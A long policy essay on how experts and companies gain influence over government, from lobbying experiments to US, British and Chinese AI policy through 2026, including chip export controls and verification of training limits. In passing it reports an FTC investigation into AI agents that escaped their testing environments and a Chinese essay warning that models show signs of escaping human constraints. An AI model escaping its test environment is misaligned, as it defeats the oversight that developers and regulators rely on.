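Political donors get more meetings with politicians, but that may be because politicians like to see people who already agree with them. Such agreement is also one of the rival explanations for any adviser's apparent influence. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, asking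 them to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone the group planned to bring had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these people as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise the same.

| The group met someone at this level or above | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
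|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Any staff member | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but it more than tripled the chance of meeting someone senior. At the level of legislative director, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 200 trials. The result for members of Congress is less certain, because it depends on five meetings in one group of offices and three in the other.

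The donors knew no more about the chemical than the constituents did, since both labels described the same kind of people. Offices may still have taken the word "donor" as a sign of commitment or expertise as well as money, and Kalla and Broockman accept that they cannot tell. They also could not show that the meetings changed anything. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the email. The House never voted on the bill.

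### Supplying the knowledge

The best experiment on knowledge comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) ran it with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains and represents mayors. At the Confederation's convention in late 2016, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters to taxpayers. Trials in several countries had found that such letters led more people to pay on time. Another 937 mayors at the convention were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they were sending reminders.

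About 32 per cent of the uninvited municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, which implies that invitations raised adoption by about 4 points on average across all invited municipalities. The estimated effect was much the same using tax officials' answers as using the mayors', so the mayors were probably not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

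In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, judged research on programmes for young children. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's result, and about three quarters changed their estimates after seeing it. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly enough by the usual statistical standard. One study in Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but officials gave it less than twice the weight. The officials could tell good advice from bad to some extent, at least when told the size of each study, whereas C. P. Snow had argued that leaders without scientific training could not.

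The reminder letters were cheap, easy to send and politically harmless. The mayors also heard about them from an organisation they trusted, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if an unknown researcher had written to them. But none of the mayors needed a long relationship with the presenter. An expert who meets a leader for only an afternoon can apparently rely on an institution's reputation, much as Frisch and Peierls relied on the standing of the MAUD Committee in 1941.

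An American programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, also tries to build personal relationships. It asks congressional offices what they need to know and pairs them with researchers who can answer. In a pilot during the Congress of 2015 and 2016, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* reports that 37 per cent of the requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem and 23 per cent were for summaries of its causes. Such reviews and summaries are problem-specific knowledge, because the offices chose the questions.

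Max Crowley and colleagues then tested the programme in Congress in a randomised trial published in 2021. Offices in the programme made more use of research in the legislation they introduced, and the researchers became more active in policy. The programme combined a relationship with researchers and tailored evidence, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. Crowley's team had also helped to develop the programme. Using research in a bill is a modest outcome, because most bills in Congress never reach a vote.

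Some of the same researchers later ran a trial with state legislators, measuring whether their outreach affected the legislators' use of research in public discourse (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*). This outcome is further from a decision, since a legislator can mention a finding in public and still vote against what it implies.

### Whose science legislators cite

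Offices that accept help from researchers are already willing to listen. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), a working paper that led to a 2025 article in *Science*, examines what policymakers use without an experimenter's help. It traces citations of scientific papers in documents from congressional committees and think tanks, the research organisations that supply each party with ideas. According to Ruiz-Branch's *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*, Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in committees and five times as often in think tanks.

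The two parties also cite different papers. In a follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined congressional reports and hearings from 1995 to 2021 and the publications of 121 think tanks. Kellogg Insight reports that these sources contained about 425,000 citations of nearly 200,000 papers, and that only 6.7 per cent of the papers were cited by both parties. This figure probably exaggerates the division, because the average paper had just over two citations and a paper with only one cannot have been cited by both parties.

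These counts are observational, so they cannot show why the parties differ. Republicans may trust scientists less, or their committees may deal with subjects that have less research to cite. Some citations may also have had no influence, because staff added them after the politicians had made up their minds. Still, the gap is hard to explain by the quality of the research, because both parties could cite the same published papers.

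### Applying the results to rare decisions

These studies apply most directly to how experts get a hearing. Officials have little time, and they decide whom to listen to using signals that may have nothing to do with knowledge of the problem. Congressional offices sent more senior people to meet people described as donors, and in 1945 James Byrnes held Leo Szilard's manner against him. A president has even less time than a member of Congress, so such signals probably matter at least as much in the White House.

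The sizes of these effects do not apply to decisions like Truman's on the hydrogen bomb. A lobbyist may need only a small change to a tax or spending bill that few other people are watching. Access helps most when opponents lack it, but committed advocates on both sides of the hydrogen bomb decision had reached Truman or his closest advisers, so one more meeting for either side would have added little.

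The Brazilian result should apply best to decisions that are cheap and within one person's power. Nixon's renunciation of toxins in 1970 was fairly close to that description, but the test ban needed Khrushchev's agreement and two-thirds of the Senate. The mayors also heard about a policy that other governments had already tested in randomised trials, which nobody can do with a nuclear treaty. A leader who cannot check the evidence has to rely more on the person presenting it, so trust probably matters more in such decisions than it did for the mayors.

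Most of these researchers measured something that comes before a decision, such as a fee, a meeting or a citation. Only Hjort and colleagues found a change in a policy that governments were carrying out. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a research review by Bombardini and Trebbi, describes lobbying's effect on the policies that governments choose as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

None of the experiments tested whether influence requires both trust and problem-specific knowledge. A test would need four groups of officials, each receiving either evidence or a bare recommendation from either a trusted adviser or a stranger. If both are necessary, only the officials who receive evidence from the trusted adviser should change their policy. The Brazilian experiment included only one of these groups, the mayors who heard evidence from a trusted host, and compared them with mayors who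 heard nothing. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. If so, the mayors' trust in their confederation would have been enough.

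## Who advises the American and British governments on AI, 2022 to 2026

A government that wants to understand the most advanced AI often has to ask the companies that make it, and government decisions can make or cost those companies a great deal of money. The confederation that told the Brazilian mayors about reminder letters, by contrast, had nothing to sell them. During the Cold War the American government owned the weapons laboratories and their secrets, so a president could open them to any scientist he trusted. Today private companies own the leading AI models, design the chips that train them, and control much of what outsiders can see. DuPont had a similar advantage in its knowledge of CFC substitutes, but atmospheric chemists could measure the ozone layer without its help.

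### The chip controls of October 2022

The first major American decision of the period drew on experts who had no products to sell. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips used to train large AI models and machines that make advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra, Jason Matheny and Saif Khan, who all worked on technology policy in President Biden's White House, had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Khan had helped to map the stages of advanced chip production there, looking for steps that only a few firms could perform. Chinese companies could design capable chips, but they relied on American design software and on manufacturing machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

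Officials learned from the map which exports China could not easily replace, but they also needed a test for which chips to restrict. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rule therefore covered chips that calculated very fast and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI in President Trump's White House in 2025, told Statecraft in the interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that, from what he had heard, White House staff had very heavily influenced Biden's chip controls. Some tightening would probably have come without the Georgetown analysts, because the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, and in 2021 a national commission on AI had recommended controls on chip-making machines. The analysts' influence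 on the choice of targets is clearer. They were independent of the chip industry, although their centre's main early funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had its own concerns about dangerous AI.

Within weeks, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, got around the test by offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes of data a second. Officials dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Although the officials understood enough to write a workable rule, Nvidia's engineers knew exactly how little they had to change to comply with it.

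### Who reached Sunak

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and promised no new law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the government's statement afterwards mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) writes that the executives' influence "appeared to prompt policy shifts", but accepts that nobody can measure it.

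Sunak seems to have been changing course before the meeting. He had announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models in April, a month earlier. Many AI researchers had also signed a public letter calling for a pause in training larger models, and in early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected scientists, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The executives probably strengthened a concern that Sunak had also heard from people with less to gain.

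Two investors had more sustained access. Ian Hogarth had warned in the *Financial Times* that April against a race to build "God-like AI". He became the taskforce's chair in June and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built AI models. Matt Clifford, who ran a firm that invested in start-ups, helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative. Both men knew the industry well, and Sunak gave each of them a specific job.

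At the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments signed a joint declaration, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute hires researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, so ministers no longer have to rely only on what companies tell them. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute's early access to models depended on promises from the companies, which had called for safety testing, so its creation is weak evidence that Sunak would have overruled them.

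### Writing the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told his staff to write an action plan in its place. Ball, who had written about AI policy at a research centre and in his own newsletter, drafted most of the plan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office, the successor to the science office that Nixon had abolished, had about 25 or 30 staff when Ball left and could not order other agencies to do anything.

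Ball's influence came from "holding the pen". Agencies' comments sometimes contradicted one another, and as the drafter he had to choose between them. To avoid leaks and stop every department from commenting on everything, he sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which turned one large consultation into 20 to 40 small ones. Agencies saw the whole text only at the end, so they could correct the passages about their own work but had little chance to object to the plan's overall balance.

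The White House tested Ball's loyalty as well as his knowledge. According to Statecraft's interview, the White House asked candidates to predict the president's position on questions he had probably never considered, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI, before hiring them. Ball does not describe arguing any point with Trump himself. The president had set the aim, American dominance in AI, and Ball had room to decide what that should mean in practice. The finished plan, published in July 2025, made more than 90 recommendations to agencies.

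Ball did most of the research before he joined the government. He thought the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas because its staff needed answers immediately and could not test their thinking in public. The office received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, and he found a small number extremely useful, including some on electricity for data centres. He also used AI models to simulate objections that agencies might raise, so he could prepare for them.

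Ball was less confident about getting agencies to carry out the plan, which could not compel them to act. He admitted that understanding how language models work did not help him get an intelligence agency to act, and that the job needed people whom the agencies already trusted. This was part of his reason for leaving soon after the plan came out. His account supports the view that influence takes both knowledge and trust, and it suggests that an adviser may have to earn that trust separately in each agency. However, he was describing his own success, within weeks of leaving.

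### Huang, Trump and the sale of chips to China

The Action Plan left open which chips American companies could sell to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made his case directly to Trump. In Ball's summary, Huang argues that China should depend on American chips, because otherwise it will build its own chip industry and flood the world market. Ball calls this reasonable if the United States also keeps chip-making machines out of China. But he thinks the government would have to limit how much better the exported chips could be than China's best, and how many Nvidia could sell. One Taiwanese company manufactures most of these chips and cannot meet demand, so each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American customers. The think tank that publishes Statecraft considers even the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip a significant risk.

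| 2025 | Huang's contact with Trump | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | Told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| 10 July | White House meeting | Assured Nvidia within days that it would grant H20 licences |
| 6 August | White House meeting | Began issuing licences, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
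| 3 December | Meeting in Washington | Said on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200, for 25 per cent |

Three of these decisions came less than a week after a meeting and gave Nvidia much of what it wanted. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave another explanation for the July decision, saying it was part of a trade bargain in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Huang's personal influence is clearest in the price. Trump told reporters in August that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

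At least twice, Huang's access also failed to get him what he wanted. In April NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after the Mar-a-Lago dinner, but officials told Nvidia the same day that the chip would need a licence. That autumn Nvidia hoped to sell China a scaled-down version of its newest chip. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials advised Trump against it before he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and Trump did not approve the sale. Huang could nearly always get a hearing, but he seems to have done best when his request also suited Trump's wish for revenue or a trade deal.

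The American government tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring companies to have a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. The rule took effect four days before Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had left less than two weeks earlier after reports about his private life. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because officials usually need months to draft such a rule.

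Huang kept his access to Trump after losing his job. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Trump had telephoned him twice while Huang was out of his post, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He also acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

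Huang told the senators in his written statement that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising profits by putting national security at risk, and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's account of Nvidia's role leaves out his efforts to change the policy. To show that those efforts decided the outcome, investigators would need a record of what Trump intended before each meeting.

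### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's officials disagreed about how closely to supervise AI companies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, worked behind the scenes for some oversight. They encouraged a voluntary review of new models, managed within the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser in 2025, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that oversight might slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition.

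In early October Trump put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force: Michael; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. The group had no statutory authority or budget and answered to Trump and Wiles (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Bessent and Vance were also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

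The Force has 120 days, so its recommendations should reach Trump in early 2027. Its four leaders have backgrounds in law, business and investment, and they will have to get most of their technical knowledge from others. Kupor told Curi that he would first consult the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries, and that the group would stay in close touch with the AI companies. He opposed fixed rules because, he said, they would assume "a static set of knowledge". That is a fair worry about a technology that changes every few months, but avoiding fixed rules also leaves officials more dependent on whoever has the latest information.

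Ferguson had meanwhile opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit research group METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. If either OpenAI or Anthropic hopes to influence the Force, it must therefore advise the man investigating it, and its lawyers may prefer that it say as little as possible about what went wrong.

Wiles left a month after the Force began. Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, reports that Trump announced the change on 6 November, days after the Republicans lost control of Congress. Wiles had spent eight months coordinating the departments that dealt with AI, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler". Miller, who took over from her, had been one of Trump's most trusted advisers, by Trump's own description,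 but nothing in the announcement suggested that he would take up her work on AI. Officials and companies that relied on Wiles to reach the president probably lost influence, as lobbyists lost revenue when the senators they had worked for left office.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

While the Force was starting work, AI companies were already warning the government about a possible threat to encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that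 might help to unlock encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI.

On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several older encryption methods. It urged them to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics and should withstand a future quantum computer.

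The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had gone further. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked both companies weeks earlier to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also writes that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. According to Barrett's (2026) *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back against these reports on 8 December.

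On 5 December, after a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

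In this case experts' information clearly changed what officials did, though it affected the timing more than the direction, because the government already planned to adopt post-quantum encryption. VandeHei writes that the companies' disclosures led the NSA to issue its warning sooner than the companies themselves had expected. The advice also put a burden on the companies, which now have to move their own systems to the new encryption by the middle of 2027 instead of several years later. But the reported request for a pause, if the NSA made it, shows that a government may act on a company's findings and still reject its view of what to do about them.

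Few people outside the companies and the NSA can check the findings. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that the civilian agency responsible for encryption standards said very little and that, as he understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke publicly, they would risk losing access to the most important event in their field. General Groves's secrecy had a similar effect on his critics in the 1940s, although in this case there is a good reason not to publish instructions for breaking encryption. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models for such dangers, so C. P. Snow's warning about a leader with only one scientist applies fairly well. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration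 has rejected or pulled back several of them.

### How companies influence policy

Capture is harder to detect than access, because the meetings are private and people disagree about what the public interest requires. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 and asked which channels of industry influence mattered most. The experts were mostly American and came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups.

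| Channel | How it works | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies define which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives use meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power steer university research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
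| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content and events, or befriend journalists | 7 |

Most of these experts feared weak regulation or none, whereas the classic theory of capture predicts that big companies will seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. A former congressional staffer compared arguing over technical details with companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, since the other side knows more and can always produce new figures. One interview mentioned companies' argument that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Huang made a related argument for selling chips to China, so companies can use the same rivalry to support quite different policies.

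Wei and colleagues do not conclude that companies had captured American AI policy, and most of the people they interviewed did not think so. The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but not how much any channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and it left out anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before the reviews of unreleased models that VandeHei describes, which may have given officials more independent information.

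### Company knowledge and government expertise

Companies answer such criticism by pointing out that officials need their knowledge. This is plainly true of encryption, because the companies found the weaknesses by testing models that nobody else had. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that such tests give defenders time to act. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that governments and industry had to share information. Wei and colleagues agree that regulators need industry's technical knowledge. But useful facts and self-interested advice often come from the same person. The former staffer recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, some of them former senior officials, who mixed real expertise with points that suited their employer.

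A government with its own experts has a better chance of telling the two apart. Wei and colleagues recommend more money and staff for public bodies that can test companies' claims, and independent funding for universities and think tanks. Britain's institute is one attempt at this, and the NSA's secret work on unreleased models is another. Such experts are hard to keep, because the companies that must follow the first AI rules will be eager to hire the officials who write them. Some experts may also owe their posts to industry, since companies have paid for technical staff in government.

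Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, argues that governments can also defer too much to technologists. In 2020 Congress created a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, and required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The underlying question was whether the cost of computing kept smaller groups out of the field. This was an economic question, but only two paragraphs of the 104-page report addressed it, and the rest focused on designing the resource. Mittelsteadt believes the cost is usually not a serious barrier. That is doubtful for the largest models, but an economist on the task force might at least have made it examine the question.

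People without technical training can also question experts effectively if they have enough time. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists had drawn up safety recommendations in 1975, and the federal government based its own guidelines on them. In 1976 the mayor insisted on a public review, and through that autumn Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to non-specialists at a local board's twice-weekly meetings. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the city passed its ordinance in February 1977. The rules evidently did not prevent Cambridge from becoming a centre of the biotechnology industry, though its universities probably explain most of that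 success.

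## Experts in AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

The residents of Cambridge could question Harvard's scientists in person before the city wrote its rules, whereas diplomats who negotiate about AI deal with a rival government whose laboratories they cannot visit. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

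### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The new talks began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carries a Chinese state television report. Experts who want to influence the talks therefore need to reach these two men, who mainly deal with tariffs and finance, or their staff.

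Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Xi called for safeguards, but Trump said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

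Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work.

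"Involved" is hard to define. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command system in which AI will sort and analyse incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command and communications to this system. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds, using only information the machine has selected, is formally involved. To write a meaningful rule, negotiators would have to specify how much time and independent information the commander must have, but a rival could not easily check that these requirements were met.

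The incident channel also needs definitions. As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Experts can help because other industries have faced the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them, by Ortega, draws on accident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report.

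### Assessment panels

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred people contributed to the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025, and some 30 countries, including China, had representatives on its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to write annual assessments. The following February, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

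These panels have given governments a common account of the evidence, but it is hard to trace any government's decision to them. Governments could use the ozone panels' findings to tighten an existing treaty, but no treaty limits the most advanced AI. Hatz reports that several scholars doubt the world could create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, partly because governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. A shared assessment might reduce that disagreement, but only if the governments with the most advanced models accept it.

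Recent attempts to go further have the same problem. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Although he can reach any national leader, he has no power to commit their countries to such a framework.

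### Unofficial dialogues and Chinese leaders

Chinese and Western scientists also meet privately, much as their predecessors did at Pugwash. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio and Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024 they agreed on a list of "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Experts from both countries were thus able to agree on specific wording, but neither government has adopted the list as policy.

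Some evidence suggests that people close to the Chinese government listen to such experts. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 华尔街见闻, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, describes conversations with leading participants in unofficial dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. The article sets out questions for the November talks, such as what counts as a major risk and how soon a government must report an incident. It does not attribute these questions to the dialogues, and people involved in the Chinese negotiations, whom it also cites, could have raised them independently.

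Chinese experts have more direct access to leaders through the Politburo's study sessions, where a specialist lectures about two dozen of the Communist Party's top officials. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke about AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University in April 2025. At the 2025 session, Xi called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. However, the leaders choose the subject and the speaker, and the party publishes Xi's remarks but not the lecture. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Zheng suggested the warning systems or Xi's staff had already decided on them.

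In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

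The essay shows that the party now allows, and perhaps encourages, its officials to take loss of control seriously. Scientists such as Yao had given similar warnings for years, so they may well have influenced the essay. But the warning also suits a country whose leading companies are behind their American rivals and would lose less from a general slowdown. A Chinese rule that held back Chinese companies for the reasons the scientists gave would be stronger evidence of their influence.

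### Checking a limit on training

Suppose that the United States and China agreed to ban any training run that used more than 10²⁷ calculations (a one followed by 27 zeros). Each would want to know whether the other was complying. The size of a run is roughly

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* the number of calculations a chip can perform each second, *u* the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, a million chips would reach the limit in about 29 days and 100,000 chips in about 290 days. Ten thousand chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small data centres, unless their owners could link many of them together.

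This explains why many researchers want to monitor chips. Hatz describes work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects and few companies make them. Negotiators could combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips a country should have | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
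| Satellite images and electricity use | Large sites, since 100,000 chips need over 100 megawatts | What the chips are doing |
| Visits to count chips | Whether the declared chips are there | Chips kept elsewhere, and how the owner uses them between visits |
| Records stored on the chips | Which training run each chip worked on | Runs on chips whose owner has altered the records |

The last kind of evidence matters most, because the chips that train a model can also answer users' questions. An inspector who finds a full data centre can't tell which they are doing, just as an inspector in 1946 could not have told whether a working uranium plant was meant for power or bombs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the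 whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check whether they got the same fingerprints.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used a tenth of a country's chips, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one chip from the run. But the calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips and that the stored records have not been falsified, and neither assumption holds today. Smugglers have taken Nvidia's chips to China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to develop their own. American sales records would not cover Chinese-made chips.

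Hidden chips are also harder to find than hidden uranium because they give off no radiation. Hatz mentions that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, a problem with no nuclear equivalent. A government that stole a model would not need a forbidden training run. Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit, since developers would get a more capable model from the same number of calculations. Companies increasingly train models on material the models generate themselves, which makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

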